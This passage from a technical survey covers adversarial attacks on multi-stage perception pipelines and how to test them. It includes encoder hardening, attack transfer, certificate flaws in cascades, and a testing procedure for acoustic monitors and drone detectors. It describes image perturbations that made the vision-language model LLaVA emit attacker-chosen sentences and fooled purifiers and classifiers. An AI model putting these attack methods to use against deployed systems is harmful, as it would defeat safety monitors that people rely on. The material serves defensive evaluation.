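In the example this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the 1% expected under independence. Independence is a poor assumption when both checks receive the same perturbed signal, because anything that fools one may also disturb the other. It may be a fair assumption for two microphones that break down at random.

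The usual mistake is to attack each check separately and multiply the success rates. Multiplying is correct if the second rate is measured on inputs that have already fooled the first check. Even the 10% ceiling holds only for the attacks tested, since an attacker who designs a perturbation against both checks may raise both rates. A check is more likely to fail independently if it uses evidence the attacker can't alter, as PoseGuard does when it compares features from different vehicles.

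### Hardening a shared encoder

When several models depend on one encoder, strengthening the encoder might protect all of them. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with a method called FARE. If $\phi_0$ is the original image encoder and $\phi$ the new one, they train $\phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

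The inner maximum is a feature-distance attack, and training adjusts the encoder's weights to counteract the change it causes in the features. Training always targets the original encoder's features for the clean image, so models built on that encoder should keep working with the adjusted one. It needs no labels and takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

The new encoder replaced the original in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and nothing else was retrained. The table shows caption quality (CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions) and question-answering accuracy under attacks that change brightness by up to 4 levels out of 255.

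| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2 levels | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The defender used no information about LLaVA, so the protection extends to downstream models that played no part in the training. It is far from complete, since attacked captions still lose more than half their score. But this attacker had a copy of the whole system, and one with only the encoder would probably do less damage. Steering the output was much harder. Attacks made LLaVA produce a chosen sentence in all 150 attempts with the original encoder, but never with the encoder trained at 4 levels.

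Hardening the encoder lowers its overall accuracy on clean images, but the effect varies between image collections. Across 13 collections, zero-shot accuracy fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with the encoder trained at 4 levels. It rose slightly on one collection of everyday objects, from 83.3% to 84.7%, but fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs, which may be why features for very different pictures suffered most. An audio encoder hardened on speech could similarly lose accuracy on other sounds, such as breaking glass, so it is worth testing on those too.

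Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, tried to reduce this cost by adding a limit on how far the clean features may move:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Here ρ is a setting, not a correlation. A small additional network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image. On a smaller version of CLIP, with both methods trained at 4 levels, average clean accuracy was 50.2% with LORE and 44.7% with FARE, against 64.0% for the original. Under attack at 4 levels, it was 22.5% with LORE and 18.2% with FARE. LORE did better on both measures but still lost almost 14 points of clean accuracy. The limit guarantees little by itself, because it only keeps an image's cosine similarity with any text within $2\sqrt{\rho}$ of its original value. For ρ = 0.1 that is 0.63, far more than enough to change which label ranks first.

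*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes a related method that uses text to guide training. These methods all apply to image encoders. The closest counterpart for speech is the hardened encoder of Mousavi and colleagues.

### Defences that fail together

Schlarmann and colleagues also gave LLaVA images crafted on a different captioning model that used the original CLIP encoder. The caption score was 25.5 when LLaVA used the original encoder and 115.9 when it used FARE trained at 2 levels, so the attack no longer worked. However, hardened encoders are also public, and a sensible attacker would craft the images on one.

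*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attacker by keeping the later part of a system fixed and varying the part before it. One experiment paired LLaVA's language model with different image encoders. Another paired an ordinary image classifier with different purifiers, which try to remove perturbations before classification. The attacker had a complete copy of one combination and made no queries to the others. Every system had handled all the test items correctly before the attack, and the budget was again 4 levels.

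Images crafted with the original CLIP encoder fooled systems with hardened encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Images crafted with FARE, a hardened encoder, fooled a system with another hardened encoder, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, nearly as often as images crafted on SimCLIP itself (12.8%). They fooled a system with TeCoA, whose training used labels, 7.0% of the time, about half the rate for images crafted on TeCoA itself (13.8%). Encoders trained in similar ways seem to have similar weaknesses. The rates are low partly because the attack was weak. It succeeded only 35% of the time on the original CLIP, whereas the attack of Schlarmann and colleagues left LLaVA with no correct answers on the same question collection.

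Purifiers shared their weaknesses much more. The table shows attack success rates for five of the eight purifiers in the study. The attacker crafted each image against the classifier alone, or against the classifier behind either a simple averaging filter or DDIM, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating network.

| Purifier in the target system | Classifier alone | Through averaging filter | Through DDIM |
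|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 100% (same purifier) | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Across eight purifiers, the attack success rate averaged 16% for images crafted on the classifier alone and 79% for those crafted through DDIM. Both kinds of image had the same perturbation budget, so perturbation size doesn't explain the difference. Some defences switch between purifiers at random so that the attacker can't know which one will run. These results suggest that switching would add little protection, because one image can defeat most of the purifiers.

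Wang and colleagues argue that a shared downstream module does not make transfer inevitable, answering the objection that the attack transfers only because all the systems contain the same classifier. The DiffPure row supports their argument, since success ranged from 6.0% to 63.6% across three tests with the same classifier. The attacker needed a surrogate that removes perturbations about as thoroughly as the target does. An averaging filter lets through patterns that DiffPure would later erase.

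Still, the attacker knew the classifier, so the study measures transfer to an unseen earlier stage and does not show harm to an unseen later one. Its subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits purifiers better than hardened classifiers. Attacks transferred between four hardened classifiers 5.8% of the time on average, compared with direct success rates of 14% to 42%.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

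If similar models fail together, an engineer could train models to be different. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves for linear models that transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are. To first order, a small step along one model's gradient has no effect on another model whose gradient is perpendicular.

*TRS* (2021) shows why perpendicular gradients are not enough in a deep network. The second model's gradient can turn as the input moves. Let β be the fastest rate at which it can change, so that a small β means a smooth model. The increase in the second model's loss is then at most

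$$\delta\cdot g_2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Perpendicular gradients remove only the first term. For a perturbation of length 0.5, the second term is 0.025 if β = 0.2 but 2.5 if β = 20.

TRS penalises two things during training: the absolute cosine between the models' gradients, and the largest gradients near each training input (the smoothness penalty). Without the absolute value, training would push the gradients in opposite directions and make the models contradict each other. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a group of models trained only for dissimilar gradients kept 56% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0% under the iterated one. A group trained with both penalties kept 44% and 15%. The smoothness penalty thus accounted for most of the benefit, and a test with only the one-step attack would have favoured the less robust method, training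 for dissimilar gradients alone.

Most of the protection also depends on the attacker having only one of the models. Suppose two models' gradients are perpendicular and the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. An attacker with both models can perturb the input in the direction midway between the two gradients and get $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, of the maximum first-order gain on each.

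*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested groups of three networks trained with TRS and two similar methods. Attacks on one member rarely fooled the others, but no member was robust by itself. This low transfer would help a system in which several models vote on the same question. It helps much less in a chain, where each stage does a different job and the classifier cannot recover what the detector missed, even if their gradients are very different. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists other such methods, all for groups of models that do the same task. Some of them separate the models' features instead of their gradients. The TRS penalty does not require shared labels, so an engineer could apply it to a sound detector and an event classifier, but whether it would work there is an open question.

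### Certificates that don't add up

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a set budget can change a model's answer on a particular input. The proof does not depend on guesses about future attacks, but certifying each part of a system does not by itself guarantee that the whole is safe.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a classifier's certificate can fail to hold for a cascade that contains it. A cascade tries several classifiers for the same task in order. It returns the first answer that a classifier can certify, and uses that classifier's certificate as its own. If none can certify an answer, it returns the last classifier's answer.

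An example with a single number as input and ε = 1 shows the flaw. A model can certify its answer if its decision boundary is more than 1 away from the input. Model A has its boundary at 0 and model B at 2.

| | Input 0.5 | Input 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A ("siren" above 0, otherwise "glass") | Siren, no certificate | Siren, certificate |
| Model B ("siren" above 2, otherwise "glass") | Glass, no answer change within 1: certificate | Glass, no certificate |
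| Cascade | Glass, certificate | Siren, certificate |

The two inputs are only 0.8 apart, but the cascade gives them different answers and certifies both. Each model's own certificate is correct, but no certificate covers the choice of which model decides. Model B's answer doesn't change, but the perturbation makes model A certifiable, and A comes first in the order, so the cascade returns A's answer instead.

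Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack, CasA. It looks for a model in the cascade whose answer already differs from the cascade's, then perturbs the input so that this model can certify its answer and the earlier ones can't. They ran it on published cascades of two to seven models. In the worst case, on handwritten digits, the cascade was accurate and issued a certificate on 96.3% of test images. CasA found a counterexample for 88.7% of those and left the cascade correct on 11.2% of the whole test set. The cascade's best single model had valid certificates for 95.5%.

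On CIFAR-10 the attack broke 3% to 18% of the certificates. Mangal and colleagues write that an attacked cascade's accuracy is "almost always" lower than the best single model's certified accuracy, but this was true in 7 of their 15 cases, all with digits. A stronger attack might raise that number. In one digit test, replacing the fast approximation in CasA with the exact calculation lowered the cascade's accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%.

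Their repair is to let the models vote. The group certifies the winning label only if

$$\text{certified votes for it} > \text{all uncertified votes} + \text{certified votes for any one rival}$$

This rule is sound because only the uncertified models can change their answers, and it assumes that they all switch to the strongest rival. With three equal votes, two certified votes for "glass" are enough to guarantee that answer. In a constructed case, three models each have certificates for 50 of 100 inputs, and two of them cover each of 75 inputs, which raises certified accuracy from 50% for each model to 75% for the group. Real models rarely overlap in this way, and Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve on single models when they used realistic data. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) instead studies cascades whose members may decline to answer.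 It bounds the cascade's average error over inputs under attack, which helps compare systems but doesn't certify any particular answer.

A detector followed by a classifier can have the same gap in its guarantee, although it isn't a cascade in this sense. A certificate for the event classifier covers changes to the clip it receives, but not a detector that drops the clip or starts it half a second late. The acoustic monitor needs one certificate that no perturbation within ε alters the detector's decision or the clip's timing, and another that none alters the classifier's label for that clip. If processing between the stages amplifies the perturbation, the classifier's certificate must allow for that too. If each stage has its certificate for 90% of recordings, both hold for at least 80%, because at most 20% can lack one or the other. Unlike the product of the two rates, this bound doesn't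 assume independence.

Even when certificates are valid, a system still needs a rule for inputs that don't get one. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can make certified models reject inputs they would otherwise have classified correctly. If the monitor discards every clip without a certificate, an attacker can hide breaking glass by preventing certification, without changing the clip's label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Position*, warn more generally that users may expect more security from a "guaranteed" model than it provides.

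## How to test a deployed audio or sensing pipeline

To learn whether an attack on the sound detector would also harm the event classifier, and how many alerts would be lost, the operator of the acoustic monitor has to run attacks through the whole pipeline and save every stage's output. Testing each model separately isn't enough, and neither is certifying each one, since a cascade can issue false certificates even when all its classifiers' own certificates are valid.

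### The procedure

The tests need two sets of recordings, one of events that should cause an alert and one of background sound that shouldn't. The attacker tries to hide the events in the first set and to cause false alarms with the second.

1. Run the clean recordings through the pipeline and save each stage's output for every clip.
2. Craft one set of perturbations against the detector alone and another against the classifier alone. Score both stages on both sets.
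3. Repeat each run with the gate held open, so that the classifier receives every clip.
4. Repeat each run with random noise of the same strength, with the gate open and with it working.
5. Keep the perturbations crafted against the detector, and replace the classifier with several others that played no part in the attack.
6. Attack the whole system with full knowledge of every stage.
7. Play the most harmful perturbations through a loudspeaker to the real device.

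With the gate open, the tester has to decide where each clip starts and ends. Using the boundaries the detector chose on the clean recording keeps timing errors out of the classifier's score. The tester can then measure the harm from bad timing with a second run, using the boundaries the detector would choose under attack.

The noise in step 4 should have the same strength as the perturbation at the classifier's input, and preferably the same mix of frequencies. Shifting the finished perturbation in time, as Zhang, Mi and colleagues did with speech tokenisers, preserves both. Without such a control, the result is hard to interpret, which is a problem with the identity drift that Dar and colleagues measured.

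The replacement classifiers in step 5 count as unseen only if their results don't influence the attack. A tester who tries ten attacks and reports the one that did the most harm to a new classifier has used that classifier's outputs to select the attack. It is safer to select the attack using one group of classifiers and report its effect on another.

For step 6, let $p_{\text{gate}}$ be the probability that the gate passes a clip, and let $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{alarm}}$ be the probabilities that the classifier gives the correct label and an alarming label. An attacker who knows both models can hide an event by solving

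$$\min_{\delta}\; p_{\text{gate}}(x+\delta)\; p_{\text{right}}(x+\delta)$$

and cause a false alarm by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\; p_{\text{gate}}(x+\delta)\; p_{\text{alarm}}(x+\delta)$$

An attacker can hide an event by making either of the two factors close to zero, but needs both to be high to cause a false alarm. Adding a gate therefore gives the attacker another way to hide events, but makes false alarms harder to cause.

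Comparing steps 2 and 6 shows how much of the system's resistance depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison in the opposite order: they start with full access to the pipeline, then remove access to the target's gradients, and finally add realistic deployment conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose the operator has 1,000 recordings of events such as breaking glass and perturbs them using only the detector's gradient. The numbers in this example are invented. The working gate passes every clean recording.

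| Input | Gate | Clips that reach the classifier | Clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Open | 1,000 | 940 |
| Matched noise | Open | 1,000 | 910 |
| Attacked | Open | 1,000 | 780 |
| Attacked | Working | 600 | 480 |

The attack reduces the number of correct results from 940 to 480, a loss of 460. The open-gate runs split this loss into three parts:

$$460 = \underbrace{(780-480)}_{\text{gate: }300} + \underbrace{(940-910)}_{\text{noise: }30} + \underbrace{(910-780)}_{\text{crafting: }130}$$

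The gate loses 300 clips and the classifier loses 160, 30 of which can be attributed to noise. The other 130 are the evidence of cross-stage transfer, because they measure how much more a perturbation crafted on the detector harms the classifier than noise does. If the clips are independent, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 3 points. With only 100 clips, the margin would be about 10 points.

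The 300 clips lost at the detector also need a noise control. If noise alone made the detector drop 50 clips that the classifier would have labelled correctly, the adversarial crafting would account for only 250 of the 300.

A tester who scores only the clips that pass the detector finds that the classifier is right on 480 of 600, or 80%, which looks like a moderate drop from 94%. But the monitor as a whole gives the correct result for only 48% of the 1,000 events. A stronger attack on the detector could make the classifier's score even more misleading. If only 50 clips passed and the classifier labelled 47 of them correctly, its score would be 94%, the same as without an attack, while the monitor missed or mislabelled 953 of the 1,000 events.

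The clips that pass are also a biased sample, because they are the ones on which the attack failed to fool the detector. They may be louder or more distinctive than the rest, and so easier to classify. Saving the results for each clip makes it possible to check:

| | Classifier right with gate open | Classifier wrong with gate open |
|---|---|---|
| Gate passes the clip | 480 | 120 |
| Gate blocks the clip | 300 | 100 |

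Here the classifier would have been right on 75% of the blocked clips, compared with 80% of those that passed.

This table also helps to decide what to repair. Repairing the gate alone would recover 300 clips. Repairing the classifier alone would recover at most 120 of the 160 losses it accounts for. The gate also blocks some of the clips that the classifier gets wrong, so recovering those takes both repairs.

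### Collisions after a correct detection

Driving researchers have done more than audio researchers to trace system failures to specific stages, although most driving studies still test components. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of attacks on vehicle perception, reports this as its first finding, and *AD$^2$* (2026) also notes that most earlier studies attack isolated perception modules. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites stop-sign attacks that fooled a detector but not the car as a reason to test on real hardware, with the car reacting to what it perceives.

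In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) checked whether the car had detected the other vehicle in each simulated collision. They studied DiffusionDrive, a driving model with a perception part and a planning part. The danger came from the other vehicle's position or path, not from altered camera images. They counted the vehicle as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The table gives the percentage of simulated episodes with each outcome.

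| Other vehicle | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Oncoming | 52.5 | 41.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| From the side | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All episodes | 27.8 | 65.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

The model had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions (27.8 out of 29.0), so Seyam and colleagues conclude that the planner is the main problem. The conclusion held when they raised the detection rate required to count a vehicle as "detected" from 0.3 to 0.7, which lowered the share from 97.8% to 89.3%. A tester of the acoustic monitor should likewise vary any threshold used to decide which stage caused a failure, and check whether the conclusion holds.

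The four categories alone don't show what caused a collision. By these figures, the car collided in about 30% of the episodes in which it detected the other vehicle, but in only 17% of those in which it missed the vehicle. Detection doesn't cause collisions, but most of the misses involved stationary vehicles, which the car usually avoided, and a detection rate just below one half may still give the planner enough warning.

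The other vehicle can also count as "detected" when the perception stage placed it a metre off or misjudged its speed, and the collision would then count as a planning failure. To separate perception errors from planning errors, a tester could give the planner the vehicle's true position and speed and see whether the car still crashes. Holding a gate open serves the same purpose, because it overrides only one stage's output.

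Seyam and colleagues also support their diagnosis with a retraining experiment. They froze the perception part and retrained only planning layers on a mix of ordinary driving and 50 generated dangerous scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision rate on the benchmark fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and a second model, SparseDrive, improved from 28.0% to 12.2%. A better planner might partly make up for perception errors, but the experiment shows that most of the improvement available from these scenes didn't require better detection.

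The acoustic monitor has no counterpart to the "missed, no collision" category, because a clip the gate blocks can't cause an alert. The category would exist if the monitor had a second microphone with its own detector, because a miss at one microphone would matter only if the other missed the event too.

### What sound-event studies have tested

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021) showed in *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* that a model's accuracy can be far from a product's. They tested Google's Nest Mini and Nest Hub, home devices that could listen for breaking glass, by breaking 48 bottles, cups and plates one or two metres away.

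| Sound | Attempts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded glass break, played through a loudspeaker | 15 | 0 |
| Real glass break, no added noise | 18 | 6 |
| Real glass break with background noise | 18 | 2 |
| Real glass break with white noise | 12 | 1 |

The researchers called the added noise an attack, but nobody had crafted it against a model, so these runs would be the noise control in the procedure above. The counts are also so small that the drop from 6 detections to 2 could be chance.

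The researchers trained their own glass-break classifier and tested it on 75 recordings of real breakages, made by phones placed next to the Nest devices. It classified all 75 correctly, whereas the devices had missed two thirds of the real breakages even without added noise. The devices' models may have been worse, or an earlier step may have discarded the sound. The researchers could not tell which because they could observe only the final alert. A manufacturer could find out by saving the output of each stage.

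In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, Ntalampiras tested crafted perturbations on only a single classifier, which sorted city sounds into background, gunshots and car crashes with 99.1% accuracy on clean recordings. Four standard attacks altered the spectrogram directly. The best of them made the classifier label background sound as a gunshot or crash almost every time, even at the lowest strength tested. The best attack at hiding a real gunshot or crash succeeded only about 15% of the time, even at the highest strength.

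That difference is a good reason to report the two kinds of attack separately. It might disappear in a pipeline, where a gate makes it easier to hide an event and harder to cause a false alarm. Ntalampiras left room echoes and transfer to other models for future work.

A newer study used perturbations that resemble differences between microphones. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, presented at the ICASSP 2026 conference, multiplied each frequency band of a spectrogram by a constant. If $x_{ij}$ is the value in band i at time j, the perturbed value is

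$$x'_{ij} = h_i\, x_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad |h_i - 1| \le \varepsilon$$

The factor $h_i$ stays the same for the whole recording, just as a cheap microphone always weakens the same frequencies. The attacker chooses only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the model, whereas an ordinary attack can change every value in the spectrogram. The researchers adapted the iterated attack by summing the gradient over time in each band before taking its sign.

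Even at small values of ε, the gradient attack clearly reduced the accuracy of two large audio classifiers, PaSST and CNN14, on everyday sounds, spoken keywords and musical instruments. The control was a random search for harmful filters within the same budget. The gradient attack was significantly more effective than the random search in every case except CNN14 on musical instruments, so a crafted filter usually did more harm than an unlucky choice of microphone would.

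This control is stricter than a single noise sample. An attacker can try many perturbations and keep the most harmful one, so a fair comparison should also use the most harmful of many random samples. For step 4, the operator of the acoustic monitor could draw many noise samples for each clip and record both the average and the worst harm.

Dettmer and colleagues tested no detector or later stage. In a pipeline with one microphone, its frequency response affects every model, so a test should apply the filter to the sound itself before the first stage. The strongest filters might then work mainly through the gate. At ε = 1 an attacker can set every factor to zero and silence the recording, which any working detector would discard. (Neither search reliably found this solution.)

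Training PaSST on filtered examples made it more robust but slightly less accurate on clean inputs. It also made training up to ten times slower. A pipeline's operator would need to check whether hardening one model this way still helps once the other model becomes the weakest part.

### Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones

An attacker can rarely edit the digital recording inside a monitor, and instead has to play a sound nearby. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change that sound before it reaches the first model, so the test should include them, along with any noise suppression or automatic volume control in the device.

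The first check is whether the device responds to unperturbed recordings played through a loudspeaker. The Nest devices ignored all 15 of these recordings. If the researchers had played only perturbed recordings of breaking glass, the attack would have seemed to succeed every time, even though the perturbation wasn't the cause. A real attacker can't alter the sound the glass itself makes, so a realistic test involves breaking real glass while a loudspeaker plays the added sound, as dos Santos and Nilizadeh did with their noise.

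Playing attacks through a loudspeaker can reverse their ranking by success rate. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) crafted recordings that made speaker verifiers accept the wrong person, then played them through three loudspeakers to three phones in a soundproof studio. The table gives attack success rates, with the playback results averaged over the nine loudspeaker-phone pairs.

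| Crafted on | Tested on | Digital file | After playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% |
| ECAPA | RawNet | 72% | 59.4% |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% |
| RawNet | ECAPA | 14.3% | 10.8% |

Among the attacks delivered to RawNet as digital files, the one crafted on RawNet itself worked best. After playback through a loudspeaker, an attack crafted on a different model, ECAPA, succeeded almost twice as often as that one. RawNet learns its own features from the waveform, while ECAPA uses standard features based on human hearing. Perturbations crafted on RawNet probably depended on details of the waveform that playback destroyed. A tester who played only the strongest digital attack through the loudspeaker would therefore have missed the more effective one.

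The attack's success also depended on the equipment. The attack crafted and tested on RawNet succeeded 21.6% of the time with the worst combination of loudspeaker and phone, and 48.3% with the best. An average over devices does not show this range, and an attacker can choose the loudspeaker.

An attacker can also prepare for playback. The researchers trained a network to imitate the loudspeakers and phones, then used its output to craft the perturbation. This raised the attack's success rate on RawNet from 33.5% to 66.9%. When they crafted the attack on three other verifiers and tested it on ECAPA, the success rate after playback rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. So if an ordinary digital attack fails after playback, that is weak evidence that a device is safe.

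The phone was only 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker and the studio had almost no background noise, which are good conditions for an attacker. A monitor on a street corner would be much farther from the loudspeaker and would also pick up noise from wind and traffic. The tests should cover the distances at which somebody could realistically place a loudspeaker.

Playback also complicates the noise control. A loudspeaker may reproduce white noise well but weaken a perturbation that lies mostly in the bass, or the reverse, so the same volume setting doesn't guarantee the same strength at the microphone. The tester should record both sounds at the microphone and match their levels there.

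### Drone localisation and detection

Acoustic systems for drones have several stages, which researchers have tested separately. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) studied a drone that works out its position indoors from the echoes of its own rotors. The attacker has a copy of the localisation model and controls a loudspeaker in the room. The loudspeaker plays one repeating sound, built from sine waves between 50 hertz and 2 kilohertz, which must mislead the model wherever the drone is.

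The attack raised the average position error from just under 5% to 37% of the room's size. In a room 10 metres across, the error would grow from roughly half a metre to 3.7 metres. Optimising the loudspeaker's position made almost no difference compared with leaving it in the middle of the room.

Shor and colleagues also added white noise to check that the attack would survive it. Their results without the attack can serve as a control for the effect of noise. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation about half that of the drone's own sound, the error was 14.7% without the attack and 35.0% with the strongest attack. This suggests that loud noise explains some of the harm, but less than half. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers limited the attack's strength at the loudspeaker, not at the drone's microphones.

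The study used simulated sound propagation and stopped at the position estimate. A real drone would pass that estimate to a flight controller, which might smooth out sudden jumps or combine it with readings from other sensors. The 37% is therefore a component-level result. To find out whether the drone would hit a wall, the researchers would need to let it fly on the attacked estimates.

They also propose a defence that changes the timing of the rotors. This shifts the drone's sound but not the attacker's, so the drone can compare recordings and subtract the attacker's part. In their tests, the error fell below 6%. The method takes several seconds, and they did not test it against an attacker who adapts the sound to it, as step 6 would require.

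Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, describes an open system for detecting other people's drones. It recognises the pattern of tones in rotor noise, estimates the sound's direction with an array of microphones, and follows that direction over time with a Kalman filter. These stages are close to those of the acoustic monitor, but the data for testing them came from different places:

| Stage | Test data | Result |
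|---|---|---|
| Detection | Real recordings | 93.8% of drone clips detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Direction | Simulated sound, eight microphones | Error of 1.6 to 4.0 degrees in heavy noise, depending on the method |
| Tracking | Simulated moving drone | Error reduced from 5.7 to 1.9 degrees |

The results are useful individually, but they can't be combined into a figure for the whole system. The direction test, for example, doesn't show what happens when the detector misses half of a drone's approach. Shulman did not test any attacks and left joining detection to localisation end to end for future work.

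Testing the detector alone also can't show how many false alarms the whole system would produce. The detector classifies one-second clips, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour if it ran constantly on clips that didn't overlap. Later stages would have to remove most of them for the system to be usable.

EchoHawk's main lesson for adversarial testing is to keep clips from the same recording session together, in either the training data or the test data. If they are split between the two, a model can score well by recognising the session's background noise. The public collection that Shulman used contains 1,332 drone files from only 257 recording sessions. Keeping related recordings together reduced one detector's score from 93.7% to 87.5%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. A better detector, based on a neural network, lost only about one point.

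The same mistake could distort several steps of the procedure. It would inflate the clean score, so the pipeline might not reach the worked example's 940 on new recordings. It could also make transfer look stronger than it is, because a replacement classifier trained on the same sessions as the detector may have learned the same background patterns. Finally, 1,000 clips cut from 20 recordings provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate recordings, so the margin of error would be far wider than 3 points.

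### What testing standards cover

International standards describe whole-system testing and adversarial testing, but mostly as separate subjects. A technical report on testing AI-based systems (ISO/IEC, 2020) covers tests of components, their integration and the complete system. It covers adversarial examples under their own heading in the chapter on machine learning, alongside topics such as training data and model updates.

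ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) is the current specification. It applies general software-testing standards to AI systems and their components. Under it, organisations choose tests according to the risks they have identified. It has sections on test levels and on specialist tests for AI models, but none specifically on attacks that spread from one component to another. An organisation that lists such attacks among its risks could use the specification to justify the procedure described here, but others could probably follow the specification while testing each model's robustness separately. ISO/IEC also has a companion specification on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Its guidance is meant to suit any technology, so testers would still have to choose the controls for a particular audio pipeline.

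Europe has a more specific test method for systems that detect drones, CWA 18150, which CEN-CENELEC announced in *New CWA for monitoring the misuse of drones* (2024). It is a workshop agreement, a kind of preliminary standard, and covers detecting, tracking and identifying drones, but not stopping them. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) describes how the method's developers reviewed more than 200 incidents, wrote ten standard scenarios, and tried out the method in Greece, Belgium and Spain.

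These trials test complete systems in the field, which most adversarial studies do not do. However, they vary the drones and the environment, and a system could presumably do well in them without ever receiving a deliberately crafted signal. The developers also describe a conflict between repeatable tests, which require controlled conditions, and realistic ones, which require changing weather and surroundings. Adversarial tests face the same conflict. The matched-noise and open-gate runs need identical recordings, so they belong in the laboratory. The field trial can then repeat a few of the most harmful attacks, alternating them with noise of the same strength while the same drone flies the same route.
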